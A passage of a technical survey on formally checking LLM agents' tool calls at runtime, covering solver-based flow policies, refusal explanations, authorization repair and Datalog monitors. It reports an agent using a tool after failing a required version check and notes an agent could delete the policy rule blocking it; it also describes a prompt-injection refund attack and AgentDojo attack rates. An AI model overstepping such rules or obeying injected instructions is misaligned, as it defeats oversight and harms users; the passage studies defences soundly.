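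Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, make this connection part of the rule itself. Their system, Agent-C, has a Before rule, which it translates into first-order logic, meaning logic with "for all" and "there exists". For a shop's customer-service agent, one such rule is roughly

```
for every time t:
  (the agent calls get_order_details at t)
    ⇒ there is an earlier t′ < t such that
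         (the agent calls find_user_id_by_email at t′)
         ∧ (the result at t′ is the owner of the order requested at t)
```

The last line lets a customer who has proved her identity see her own order but nobody else's. Before each tool call, Z3 checks the rule together with the record of the run. If the result is sat, the call may go ahead, as in FAVA.

A second problem is that evidence can go out of date. Suppose the tests pass, the agent edits the code again, and then it commits. An earlier node still records that the tests passed, and nothing in FAVA's definition of Seen cancels that fact after an edit. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this kind of failure, in which an agent makes a lasting change based on an approval or version check that was valid earlier in the run but no longer is. A policy could instead use a fact such as tests_passed_since_last_edit,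 which is true only if there is no edit between the tests and the commit. The solver's constraint would keep the same form, but computing Seen would take more work.

FAVA's obligations also cover only earlier actions. They can require tests before a commit, but they can't require an agent that opens a file to close it later. Agent-C has an After rule for such cases. Opening the file doesn't break the rule, because the agent may still close it. Kamath and colleagues therefore use Z3 to check whether the run so far has at least one continuation that obeys every rule. Requiring every continuation to obey the rules would be too strict, since an agent could usually break one later. If the agent stops with the file still open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. Anand and colleagues handle unfinished duties by blocking the agent's call to declare its task complete.

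### Soundness on a finite graph

Zhang and colleagues state that if the solver finds a solution, the grants in that solution obey every rule that forbids a flow. This soundness guarantee assumes a finite, validated graph and a fixed translation of the policy into constraints. They don't give a detailed proof, but a short one follows from the propagation formula.

A label reaches a node if the graph has a path to it from a node that gets the label from direct evidence or the policy. The path may use data edges and policy-control edges, but no node on it may apply a trusted sanitizer for that label.

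1. At the start of the path, the evidence or the policy forces the label's H variable to be true.
2. If the variable is true at one node on the path, the propagation constraint makes it true at the next. The path is finite, so the variable is true at the end as well.
3. Now suppose that every label in a forbidden rule reaches node v, and that a solution grants v a capability matching the rule's sink. By step 2, all the relevant H variables are true, so the rule's constraint is false. A solution must satisfy every constraint, so no such solution exists.

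In the second state of the status example, the path runs from n2 through n3 to n4. H[n4,secret] must be true in any solution, and the post needs the network, so there is no solution.

A similar argument shows that the solver returns unsat only when the graph contains a forbidden flow or the action has an unmet obligation. If the required grants create no forbidden flow and every obligation is fulfilled, we can satisfy every constraint by making each H variable true exactly where its label reaches, granting the required capabilities and refusing the optional ones. The answer is then sat. The gateway can still block an action after a sat answer, for example when the Permission IR marks the task as ambiguous.

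The graph of a run so far is always finite, which keeps the formula simple. Zhang and colleagues write one of their rules with "for all v", but FAVA can replace this with one constraint per node. Agent-C's formulas also cover events that haven't happened yet, so "for all" is harder to remove from them.

The guarantee covers only the graph, so flows with missing edges fall outside it.

### Why a refusal stands

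The formal property from the previous section, that a refused action stays refused however much taint is added, has an equally short proof. Zhang and colleagues write G ≤ₜ G′ when G′ adds only taint to G, and keep the policy and the required capabilities fixed.

The propagation formula can be split into separate implications, one for each piece of evidence and one for each incoming edge. A new label or edge adds an implication, and a new node adds its own constraints, but none of these additions removes an existing constraint. The constraints for G′ therefore include all those for G, so if the constraints for G are unsatisfiable, the constraints for G′ are too.

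Suppose the gateway refuses the post and the agent then opens a customer list labeled "pii". The graph gains a node, a label and perhaps some edges, but the path from .env to the post and the rule against it remain, so the solver still returns unsat.

Unlike a refusal, an approval can become invalid when constraints are added, because they can turn sat into unsat. A gateway could reasonably store a refusal until an event might lift it, but it needs to run the solver again before acting on an old approval.

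The property excludes trusted sanitizers, approved releases and fulfilled obligations because they can remove or weaken constraints. When a node applies a trusted sanitizer, a constraint that the label is absent replaces the implication that would have carried the label into the node. If the agent replaces summary.md with a redacted version and tries again, the new post takes its data from the redacted version, so the secret no longer reaches it and the answer can change from unsat to sat. An approved release similarly lifts the restriction on a label within the scope that the policy allows.

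Fulfilling an obligation also weakens a constraint. Before the tests pass, A[v,commit] ⇒ Seen(tests_passed,v) forbids granting the commit. After they pass, Seen(tests_passed,v) is true, so the constraint no longer restricts anything.

The theorem also applies to a particular node and its incoming edges, not to every tool call with the same arguments. Suppose a copy command overwrites summary.md with the contents of notes.md, and the graph records notes.md as the only source of the new version. The agent can then make the same call as before, posting summary.md to status.example.com, and the solver can approve it without any sanitizer. The earlier refusal doesn't apply because the new call is a separate node that depends on different data.

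## What does a counterexample look like at runtime, and what is done with it?

The solver returns only "unsat" when it rejects the post in the status example. A sat answer would come with a model that gives specific values, but an unsat answer has none. FAVA therefore has to recover the path from .env to the status site in a separate step to explain the rejection.

### The second solver pass

Zhang and colleagues describe this step in a single sentence. After an unsat answer, a second solver pass fixes the required grants and extracts the violating node, the label, the sink and the tainted paths. They don't publish the constraints for this pass. One version that fits the description replaces the rule with its opposite, so that the solver looks for a violation:

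```
H[n1,secret] = false                            notes.md has no label
H[n2,secret] = true                             .env is secret
H[n3,secret] = (H[n1,secret] ∨ H[n2,secret])    both files flow into summary.md
H[n4,secret] = H[n3,secret]                     summary.md flows into the post
A[n4,net:send] = true                           the post needs the network
H[n4,secret] ∧ A[n4,net:send]                   the post breaks the rule
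```

The solver returns sat, and its model is the counterexample, with the label true at n2, n3 and n4 and false at n1. For a policy with many rules, the last line would become "some node breaks at least one rule", and the model would show which node and which rule.

This version uses equals signs instead of the first pass's arrows, because arrows allowed the solver to label notes.md as secret for no reason. That was harmless in the first pass, but here the explanation would give the wrong file as the cause.

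To find the path, the software starts at n4 and follows incoming edges back to nodes where the label is true. The only edge into n4 comes from n3. Two edges lead into n3, from n1 and n2, but the label is false at n1, so the search continues to n2. The policy labels n2 directly, so the search stops there. In forward order, the path is n2 → n3 → n4.

A run may contain several such paths. If summary.md also used a file of private keys and the explanation named only .env, someone could remove the password from the summary's inputs and find that the next attempt failed because of the keys. Keeping every labeled node and edge avoids this.

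Some checkers look for a violation from the start. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance tests for agents, uses Z3 to search for a short run on which its generated checks conflict with its model of how the tools behave. If the result is sat, Z3 returns that run. *ATA* (2025) applies the same idea to insurance. To decide whether a policy covers Alice, it checks whether the policy's terms are consistent with the statement "Alice is not covered". If they are, the claim that she is covered fails, and the solver's model is the counterexample. If they aren't, Alice is covered, and the solver can return the terms that prove it.

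### Unsat cores

Such a list of terms is an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that already conflict with one another. Cores offer another way to explain a refusal. For the post, the core is:

```
H[n2,secret] = true                    .env is secret
H[n2,secret] ⇒ H[n3,secret]            .env flows into summary.md
H[n3,secret] ⇒ H[n4,secret]            summary.md flows into the post
A[n4,net:send] = true                  the post needs the network
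¬(H[n4,secret] ∧ A[n4,net:send])       no secrets over the network
```

The full query had one more constraint, which carries the label from n1 to n3. The core omits it because notes.md is not involved in the conflict. The two remaining arrows give the path, so a gateway could build its explanation from the core without a second pass. The core is minimal because the solver can satisfy any four of its five constraints.

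Solvers don't always return a minimal core, and in some configurations they return none. Software can then find a minimal core by removing constraints one at a time and putting back any whose removal makes the rest satisfiable. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses cores to find contradictions among a language model's answers, has this kind of deletion method as a fallback. A query can also have several cores. If the summary drew on both .env and the private keys, there would be a core for each, and the solver might return only one.

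How much a core explains depends on how the programmer divides the constraints. If the whole graph were one constraint, the core would show only that the graph conflicts with the rule. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for the packaged skills that agents load, splits each rule into one condition per event, so the core identifies the event at fault. It also checks each rule in a separate query, so each core involves only one rule.

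### The record of a leak

A gateway can store the explanation as a structured record. The record below uses fields that Zhang and colleagues name, but its layout is illustrative because their paper gives no example.

```
rule broken:   secret -> net:*
node:          n4, post summary.md to status.example.com
label:         secret
sink:          net:send
path:          n2 -> n3 -> n4
evidence:
  label at n2: the policy lists .env as secret
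  n2 -> n3:    data edge, observed
               (logged read of .env, then logged write of summary.md)
  n3 -> n4:    data edge, observed
               (summary.md is an argument of the proposed post)
```

A reader can use the evidence to check each step. For example, someone who doubts the edge from n2 to n3 can open the log and confirm that the agent's model had read .env before it wrote the summary. The path shows only that the password could have reached the site.

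### The record of a missed obligation

A different record is necessary when an agent edits some code and proposes a commit without running the tests. No secret moves anywhere, so there is no label and no tainted path. The core has three constraints: the commit needs its grant, the grant requires an earlier event showing that the tests passed, and the log contains no such event. Zhang and colleagues don't specify what their second pass returns in this case. By analogy with the first record, it could be:

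```
rule broken:   commit only if tests_passed
node:          m2, commit
capability:    commit (required)
missing:       an event before m2 that establishes tests_passed
events before: m1, edit code
```

This explanation depends on the log being complete. Li and colleagues explicitly treat the recorded run as a closed world, in which anything absent from the record is assumed not to have happened. If the agent had run a build script that ran the tests internally, and the log showed only the script, the code would wrongly count as untested.

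Their main example has the same form. An agent processing dashcam video estimates how the camera moved, then uses that estimate to find moving objects. The rule requires checking the estimate before any later step uses it. The agent checks only the final output, so each step looks normal on its own. The core contains a single condition, from the step that used the unchecked estimate.

A useful record also distinguishes an event that never happened from one that happened and failed. Li and colleagues tested a set of skills for Databricks, a data-processing platform, with stand-ins for the real command-line tools. The skills require the agent to stop if its version of the Databricks tool is older than 0.292.0. The agent ran the version check, got a result that didn't meet the requirement, and used the tool anyway. "No successful version check" is correct here, but an operator would also want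 to see that the check ran and failed.

### The gateway's three outcomes

Zhang and colleagues describe the gateway as either allowing or blocking an action. Only one of the two kinds of block comes with a counterexample.

| Solver's answer | Risk recorded in the Permission IR | Gateway's decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | benign | allow | the capabilities granted |
| unsat | any | block | a counterexample |
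| sat | sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous | block | no counterexample |

Suppose a user tells an agent to "share whatever the team needs", and the agent proposes to post an unlabeled file to a site that no rule forbids. The solver returns sat. The gateway still blocks the post if the language model that extracted the Permission IR marked the task as ambiguous because the user didn't specify what to share.

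A second pass cannot produce a path for this refusal, because the graph contains no violation. The best available explanation is the risk marking and the text that led to it. After a leak, someone may need to change the data or the policy, but a clearer request from the user could be enough to resolve this refusal. A log should therefore record which kind of block occurred.

These extra blocks depend on a language model's judgement of the task, so they aren't covered by the proof that an unsat answer always reflects a forbidden flow or an unmet obligation. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they prefer to block unclear cases by default rather than ask a person.

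### After a block

Zhang and colleagues say the gateway "surfaces" the violating path, but they don't specify whether it goes to a log, a person or the agent. How the path can be used depends on where it goes.

A log lets someone investigate later. If it contains the counterexample, the graph and the policy version, an auditor can rerun the query and confirm the answer. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor called ARM that protects its log with a chain of hashes. Each hash is a short fingerprint that ties an entry to the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.

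A person can decide whether an exception is reasonable, and the path lets the system ask a specific question instead of giving a vague warning, such as "This summary may contain data from .env. Post it anyway?" But frequent questions are a burden. *Sapien* (2026) returns refusals to the agent for this reason, arguing that sending them to the user would shift the work of enforcement onto the user. Li and colleagues let whoever runs the agent choose whether to stop the run, ask for approval, or restore an earlier checkpoint and let the agent make a new plan.

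Explaining why an action was blocked can help the agent complete the task. In an example from *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), Alice asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. An attacker named Eve has written a note in Alice's transaction history instructing the agent to send the money to Eve. The gateway blocks that transfer and returns a warning in place of the tool's result, explaining that the recipient doesn't match Alice's request. The agent then sends the money to Bob.

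Palumbo and colleagues' system returns similar feedback when untrusted text has influenced an email that would send out sensitive data. It tells the agent not to email external addresses, so that the agent stops or tries a different action instead of repeating the call. *Soteria* (2026) also returns the reason for a refusal and lets the model retry.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to tell an agent why its call was refused. The gateway checks calls against rules written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. Some agents learned only that the call hadn't run. Others also received the failed rule, the supporting evidence and a hint in plain language, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". After a refusal, agents recovered 48 actions with this feedback and 34 without it.

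With feedback, overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without any gateway. Four of the five models improved, but the largest fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Sankar and colleagues ran each customer-service task once per condition, and the models' output was somewhat random, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The results modestly support explaining refusals, at least to the small and medium-sized models in the test.

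The gateway must also check the revised call. *Environment Steering* (2026) returns the failed constraint and the data that the new call should use, then checks both the new arguments and their origin. *AgentVisor* (2026) returns the violated rule, the reason and the conditions that a correct call must meet. The agent gets one chance to revise the call, which then runs immediately. This is faster, but a mistaken or manipulated revision could cause the harm that the first check prevented. FAVA would check the second attempt like any other effectful action.

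### Finding a way around the conflict

The core also shows where a conflict could end, because removing any of its constraints makes the rest satisfiable. In the status example, each constraint corresponds to a different change:

| Constraint in the core | Change that would remove it | Who could make the change |
|---|---|---|
| .env is secret | decide that the file needs no protection | the policy's owner |
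| .env flows into summary.md | start again without reading .env, or redact it first | the user or the agent |
| summary.md flows into the post | post a file that doesn't depend on .env | the agent, if the file meets the request |
| the post needs the network | skip the post | the user or the agent |
| no secrets over the network | approve an exception | the policy's owner |

The agent must not be able to make the first or last change on its own. A repair method from outside agent security shows the risk. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a language model translates a written problem into constraints. If a solver finds that they conflict, the system returns a minimal core to the model, which can correct or delete a constraint that misstates the problem, or leave everything unchanged if the problem has no solution. The loop runs at most three times.

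That works when the model translated the constraints itself. But an agent that could edit the policy in the same way could remove the rule that blocked it. The second option is more useful here because it gives the agent a well-supported reason to report that it can't complete the task under the current rules.

Software can sometimes repair a refused call without asking the model. Sankar and colleagues describe an account with a budget of 100 units, of which 60 are already spent. A proposal to spend 70 fails, but if the task allows a smaller amount, a search can replace it with 40 and prove that the new call obeys the policy. They have run this search only on recorded refusals, where it repaired 88 of the 252 caused by argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Their live gateway doesn't use it yet. Someone also has to specify which edits preserve the user's intent. For example, posting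 notes.md instead of the summary would avoid the secret, but the user didn't ask for that.

### Repairing the authorization

Sometimes an action is acceptable but lacks a fact or an approval. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, Tongji University, September 2026) studies how to ask for only what is missing. It mainly addresses the case where a user changes part of an earlier instruction. Restarting the approval would waste the user's time, but relying on the old approval could be unsafe.

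Their Authorization Closure Graph (ACG) contains what the user has approved, facts from trusted sources such as an airline's database, and consequences calculated from both. An edge means one item depends on another, so the graph tracks whether approvals are valid, while FAVA's graph tracks flows of data. Each item has a version number, and when an item changes, the system updates only the items that depend on it.

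In one example, a user books flights for passengers A and B, with a limit of $100 on B's fare. B's fare is $80. The user then moves B's trip to another date, which raises the fare to $120. The payment amount is up to date but no longer approved, because it exceeds the limit. The system asks the user to raise B's limit and doesn't reopen A's booking.

Before each action that changes something, the system makes one of three decisions:

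- It authorizes the action if every fact and approval is in place.
- It blocks the action if it would break a business rule that the user has no power to waive.
- It asks for a minimal repair if something is missing that a trusted source or the user could supply.

To find the minimal repair, the system starts with M, the set of everything missing. It then drops each item that would follow automatically from another missing item. Writing m′ ≺ m when m follows from m′ in this way, the remaining set is

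```
F = { m in M : there is no m′ in M with m′ ≺ m }
```

Suppose M contains p, d₁, d₂ and q. Once the system has p, it can derive d₁ and then d₂, while q is a separate approval. F is therefore {p, q}.

F is the smallest sufficient set. The graph has no cycles, so tracing any missing item back through the items it follows from ends at a member of F. Every missing item is therefore in F or follows from something in F. No member of F follows from another missing item, so any set that covers everything must include all of F.

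Some consequences always need their own approval. If a user pays for a $348 flight with a $500 certificate and the airline doesn't refund the balance, the user loses $152. Approval of the flight and the payment method doesn't cover that loss, so the user must approve it separately. The software, not the agent, sends the approval request, which shows the exact action and its consequences. Only the reply "CONFIRM" counts as approval, and it permits the action to run once.

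The proof covers only a single check. A new fact may reveal another missing approval, so the whole conversation may not be as short as possible. The method also does not look for a different plan that would need fewer approvals.

Wang and colleagues tested ACG with three models on 164 simulated airline and retail tasks. Agents took at least one unsafe action in 75 of the 492 runs without ACG and in 8 with it. Task success stayed the same or improved in five of the six combinations of model and domain. Language models played the users and did most of the safety review, and a person settled disagreements.

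On the airline tasks, adding repair to a system that only checked actions raised the share of tasks completed safely from 64% to 72%, from 60% to 64%, and from 66% to 70% for the three models. Each figure comes from one run of 50 tasks, so one task accounts for two percentage points.

The clearest evidence for asking only for the minimal set comes from ClosureBench, a set of 936 cases. When the system could get at most four missing items answered, ACG reached the right outcome in 91.7% of cases, compared with 69.4% for asking about every missing item. With a limit of 16, the figures were 100% and 91.7%. Neither method allowed an unsafe action, so the benefit was fewer questions. Reusing old approvals without checking whether they were still valid led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. Wang and colleagues constructed the cases to contain repeated changes and redundant requests, so the results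 don't show how often either occurs in practice.

In FAVA's terms, this kind of repair suits a missed obligation but usually not a forbidden flow, unless the policy lets the user release the label.

### What an explanation can reveal

If an agent is following injected instructions, any explanation it receives may also help the attacker. Chinaei points out that a refusal can reveal that a protected record exists, or what kind of data it holds, and that the agent can pass this on in a later permitted message.

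The counterexample for the status post reveals fairly little, because the agent has already performed every event on the path. Refusing a file read can reveal more, because the agent may not know what the file contains or whether it exists. A gateway can reduce this risk by keeping the full record in the log and sending the agent a shorter message that uses the same wording for forbidden and missing files.

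If an attacker wrote the passage that supports a label or an edge, quoting it in the explanation would repeat the attacker's text in a message that appears to come from the gateway. Referring to the log entry instead would avoid this.

ARM also records each refusal as a node in its own graph and links the next tool call to it. Nobody can see whether the refusal influenced the model's next decision, so ARM treats the next call as influenced and sometimes flags a harmless one. In a small test, ARM blocked all three attack scenarios, while a simpler system that tracked only returned data missed them. FAVA's published graph has no node type for refusals. Adding one would let later checks account for a refusal even after the gateway had removed the refused action's constraints from the solver.

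## Does checking the graph need an SMT solver?

Checking the graph doesn't need an SMT solver for the rules that Zhang and colleagues print. The solver rejected the post in the status example without guessing any values, because each step followed from the one before. The same is true of every query that Algorithm 1 builds from Boolean labels, fixed edges and required grants, so a short graph search gives the same answers. A solver becomes useful when a rule leaves something to choose or involves a value that isn't known yet.

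Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this objection. The argument below, and the one about optional grants after it, are derivations from their printed algorithm.

### Horn clauses

A clause is a list of variables joined by "or", some of them with "not" in front. A Horn clause has at most one variable without "not". An arrow such as H[n3] ⇒ H[n4] is a Horn clause in disguise, because it means the same as ¬H[n3] ∨ H[n4]. Here is the status example after the agent has opened .env, with "secret" left out of the variable names:

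```
H[n2]                   .env is secret
¬H[n1] ∨ H[n3]          notes.md flows into summary.md
¬H[n2] ∨ H[n3]          .env flows into summary.md
¬H[n3] ∨ H[n4]          summary.md flows into the post
A[n4]                   the post needs the network
¬H[n4] ∨ ¬A[n4]         no secrets over the network
```

Everything else in Algorithm 1 has this form too. A forbidden rule with several labels and capabilities splits into one clause per capability, with every variable negated. FAVA computes Seen before calling the solver, so an obligation either holds automatically or reduces to ¬A[v,commit]. A sanitizer adds a clause requiring the old label to be absent, and may add another requiring a new label to be present.

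Unit propagation can solve any set of Horn clauses:

1. Find a clause that consists of a single variable without "not", and set that variable to true.
2. Cross out the negation of that variable wherever it appears.
3. Repeat. If a clause has nothing left in it, the answer is unsat.
4. If no clause with a single un-negated variable remains, set all the other variables to false. The answer is sat.

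The last step works because every remaining unsatisfied clause contains a negated variable. A Horn clause has at most one variable without "not", and a clause with only that variable would have triggered step 1. The procedure crosses out each occurrence of a variable at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the formula's length. No known method guarantees this for general Boolean formulas.

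In the example, this produces the same chain as before, from H[n2] through H[n3] to H[n4], and removes both parts of the rule against sending secrets. Without the two .env clauses, step 1 applies only to A[n4], and step 4 sets every label to false.

The labels become true in the order in which a search would visit the nodes. This Python function does the search directly, starting from the secret nodes and stopping at any node that applies a trusted sanitizer:

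```python
from collections import deque

def find_leak(edges, secret, network, clean=()):
    came_from = {n: None for n in secret}
    queue = deque(secret)
    while queue:
        n = queue.popleft()
        if n in network:
            path = [n]
            while came_from[path[0]] is not None:
                path.insert(0, came_from[path[0]])
            return path
        for m in edges.get(n, []):
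            if m not in came_from and m not in clean:
                came_from[m] = n
                queue.append(m)
    return None

before = {"n1": ["n3"], "n3": ["n4"]}
after  = {"n1": ["n3"], "n2": ["n3"], "n3": ["n4"]}
redact = {"n1": ["n3"], "n2": ["n5"], "n5": ["n3"], "n3": ["n4"]}

print(find_leak(before, [], {"n4"}))               # None
print(find_leak(after, ["n2"], {"n4"}))            # ['n2', 'n3', 'n4']
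print(find_leak(redact, ["n2"], {"n4"}, {"n5"}))   # None
```

The search returns the path along with the decision, so it doesn't need a second pass. For a rule about several labels, the software can find the nodes that each label reaches and check whether any node with network access has all the labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA without the solver, and it made many more mistakes. But they replaced the solver with a local rule that doesn't follow paths, so the result supports following paths, which a graph search also does.

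Simplicity is the best reason to prefer the search. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough for people to analyse and test completely, and Z3 is a far larger program than the function above. Speed is a weaker reason, since Z3 can also solve these formulas without guessing. With the solver, though, a policy's owner can later add a rule that isn't a Horn clause without anyone writing a new checker.

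### Optional grants

The printed rules only restrict grants, so a gateway could refuse every optional request without running an optimiser. Setting an optional grant to false can't break a forbidden rule or an obligation, and it never raises the penalty.

A rule that offers a choice of optional grants is different. Suppose every post must leave a record, either in a local log or in an email to an auditor:

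```
A[n4,net:send] ⇒ A[n4,log] ∨ A[n4,email]
```

Written as a clause, this rule has two variables without "not", so it isn't Horn. If the log has a penalty of 1 and the email a penalty of 3, Z3 picks the log. If another rule forbids writing this data to the log, Z3 picks the email. When many rules share the same options, finding the smallest set of grants becomes a version of the set cover problem. No known method solves that problem quickly on every input, so a solver is a sensible tool for it.

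### Loops in the graph

FAVA's soundness guarantee requires a finite graph but allows loops. Edges between events normally point forward in time, but a loop can arise if one node stands for a file throughout the run. Suppose an agent uses notes.md to write summary.md, copies a line of the summary back into notes.md, and then proposes to post the summary. With nodes a for notes.md, b for summary.md and p for the post, the edges are a → b, b → a and b → p. Nothing in the run is secret.

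FAVA's main query checks whether a safe assignment exists. The arrows in the loop require *a* to have the label if *b* has it, and *b* to have it if *a* does. Setting the label to false for both satisfies these requirements, so the solver returns sat and the loop doesn't cause a wrong result.

A search for a violation can go wrong here. To keep the solver from inventing labels, such a search may use equals signs instead of arrows:

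```
H[a] = H[b]
H[b] = H[a]
H[p] = H[b]
A[p] = true
H[p] ∧ A[p]             the post breaks the rule
```

The solver can make every variable true. Then notes.md and summary.md are each secret because the other is. A checker that blocks whenever it finds a violation would block this harmless post. In FAVA the second pass runs only after the main query has returned unsat, so a loop couldn't cause a refusal by itself. It could still make the explanation name a file in the loop instead of the real source of the leak.

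One remedy is to create a new node each time a file changes, so that every edge points forward in time. Another is to give each node a number d and let a label spread only from lower numbers to higher ones:

```
H[v] ⇒ direct evidence or a policy label at v,
       or (H[u] ∧ d[u] < d[v]) for some u with an edge to v
```

The loop can't justify its own labels, because d[a] would have to be lower than d[b] and d[b] lower than d[a]. A graph search avoids circular justification because it starts from nodes whose labels are already justified and visits each node at most once.

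### Unknown values and real choices

FAVA's printed encoding contains only true-or-false variables and uses none of the theories in "satisfiability modulo theories" (SMT). FAVA matches paths and hosts against the policy's patterns before the solver starts.

Some rules can't be checked from the graph's nodes and edges alone. Suppose a user lets an agent spend $500 on a trip. The agent has paid $320 for a flight and now proposes to book a hotel whose final price will be between $150 and $190. The total must stay within the limit whatever the final price is, so the booking should be rejected because the total could reach $510. A reachability search can establish that both payments come from the same budget. But if the highest possible hotel price were $170, the booking would be acceptable and the graph would have the same nodes and edges, so no search over them can decide the case.

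A solver can look for a price that breaks the rule:

```
150 ≤ h,   h ≤ 190,   320 + h > 500
```

This is satisfiable, for instance with h = 185, so the gateway should block the booking. With an upper limit of 170 it is unsatisfiable.

This case is still too simple to justify a solver, because ordinary code could add the highest price to the cost of the flight. The solver saves work when several unknown values affect one another, for example when a later flight is cheaper but adds a night at the hotel. A gateway often knows every value when the agent acts, in which case it only has to evaluate the rule.

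| Rule | If the gateway knows every value | Where a solver helps |
|---|---|---|
| spend no more than $500 | add the amounts | some prices are unknown and depend on each other |
| act within 7 days of approval | compare two dates | the action may run at any time in a window that depends on other events |
| never upload from a private folder | compare one path with the pattern | finding out whether any path fits both an allowed and a forbidden pattern |
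| contact only approved hosts | look up one host | finding out whether one set of host patterns covers another |

An "or" in a policy doesn't always need a solver either. "Allow the post if the file is public or the recipient is a colleague" splits into two Horn clauses, one for each condition. "Store the file in archive X or archive Y" may need one, because it leaves a choice of archive and other rules may restrict each archive differently.

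*Agenra* gives an example of a choice among grants, using permissions that run out. An agent's list has one single-use permission to delete object B, followed by one to delete object A. If the first permission is widened to cover either object, the agent can no longer complete the legitimate task of deleting both when it deletes A first. Agenra counts each call against the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened permission and leaves only the one for A.

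A solver could find a better assignment. Write u[A,1] for "the deletion of A uses permission 1":

```
u[A,1] ∨ u[A,2]          the deletion of A needs a permission
u[B,1]                   only permission 1 covers B
¬u[A,1] ∨ ¬u[B,1]        permission 1 works once
```

The solution assigns A to permission 2 and B to permission 1. A standard matching algorithm could also find this assignment, but it might not be enough if other conditions, such as a spending limit, linked the choices. The widened list also lets the agent delete A twice, once under each permission, and neither method would fix that.

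Agenra doesn't search for assignments during a run. Each call must fit both a list from the user and a ceiling set by the application, and it uses up its permissions before the tool runs, so a failed email still counts as a send. When someone revises a list, a check in Lean tests whether the new list can match every successful use of permissions under the old one while the usage counters stay consistent with each other. If it can, every sequence of calls that the old list allowed still works. Among 51 test revisions, the checks certified all 21 that preserved the legitimate sequences and none of the 30 that didn't.

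Such a certificate doesn't mean the new list is safe. Raising the limit on sends in a report-delivery application preserved every old sequence but also permitted a second send. FAVA's printed encoding has no counters, so it would need an addition to enforce such a limit.

### PCAS and Datalog

If a policy mainly needs to follow paths, its writers can use Datalog, a logic language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, February 2026) describes PCAS, a system that uses a language based on Datalog. The paper was later revised as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, and the system was renamed FORGE.

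PCAS records messages, tool calls and tool results as nodes in a graph without loops. An edge means one event depends on another. Before an action runs, the monitor examines its backward slice, which contains every event the action depends on, directly or through other events. For the post in the status example, the slice contains the write of summary.md and the reads of both files.

Two rules find these dependencies, with ":-" meaning "if":

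```
Depends(dst, src) :- Edge(src, dst).
Depends(dst, src) :- Depends(dst, mid), Edge(src, mid).
```

The edge from n3 to n4 gives Depends(n4, n3). Together with the edge from n2 to n3, that gives Depends(n4, n2). Because the bottom rule uses Depends in its own condition, the pair covers chains of any length. A policy for the status example could look like this:

```
Secret(n) :- Reads(n, ".env").
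Secret(n) :- Edge(m, n), Secret(m), not Sanitizes(n).
Denied(a) :- SendsOut(a), Secret(a).
```

A Datalog rule without "not" is a Horn clause, so these lines do nearly the same thing as FAVA's constraints. PCAS allows "not" as long as no fact can depend on its own absence. These lines meet that condition because the engine can compute which nodes are sanitizers before it computes which are secret. PCAS also uses "not" in its main rule, which authorises an authenticated caller's action if some rule allows it and no rule denies it.

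Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog because every action has to wait for the check. Datalog can follow chains of any length and still finishes in polynomial time. Simple database queries always finish but can't follow such chains, while Prolog, a more powerful logic language, can follow them but may run forever. PCAS also updates its earlier results when the graph grows instead of recomputing everything. In tests of the later version with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor.

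Datalog also lets a policy's author decide which paths count. In one case study, five agents research drug side effects using the US Food and Drug Administration's drug label database. Each agent needs a supervisor's approval in its own session, so the rule follows only dependencies within that session. A built-in function that only checks whether one node can reach another might accept an approval from another agent's session. Without the monitor, agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. With it, none got through, and all 15 runs still reached the right answer.

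The February paper's best-known result is a rise from 48% to 93% on simulated customer-service tasks. Palumbo and colleagues call these figures policy compliance in one place and task pass rates in another. They found no violations in the runs with PCAS, so the remaining 7% presumably includes tasks that failed for other reasons. The revised paper reports task success separately, with much smaller gains, from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks.

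Another test in the revised paper suggests that the choice of rules can matter a lot even when the engine stays the same. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. The first policy blocks consequential calls once the agent has untrusted text in its context. The second checks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from. Agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the first policy and 62.5% under the second. Attacks took effect in 0.3% of runs under the first and 0.2% under the second. Without either policy, agents completed 83.7% of the tasks, but 14.1% of attacks succeeded.

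### Tether and labels without a graph

A monitor can also work without the graph by storing only the current labels. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for agents that run shell commands.

Tether's state has three parts. T is the label of everything in the agent's context. The map σ gives the label of each file and network address, and a third part records whether the agent has administrator rights. The operator ⊔ combines labels, as ⊕ did in Denning's model. Tether translates commands into 11 kinds of abstract action, including these:

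| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| read file r | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) |
| write to file r | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T |
| copy file s to file d | σ(d) becomes σ(s), combined with the location label of d's folder |
| delete file r | σ(r) becomes the lowest label |
| upload file s | no change, but the policy checks the labels first |

In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and proposes the same upload again. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. Copying a file doesn't change T, because the contents never enter the language model's context, so an agent can move confidential files and still upload public ones. Reading a confidential file into its context restricts the agent much more, as in the status example.

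Since each copy passes the label on, one rule covers chains of any length. Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services that searches a log of past events but has neither file labels nor recursion. A Dogwood rule that catches one copy misses a chain of two, so each chain length needs its own rule. With m kinds of copying action, covering every chain of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies need 120 patterns, none of which matches a chain of five. A broad rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a report copied from a public template. Avoiding these failures requires recursion or stored labels, and neither needs a solver.

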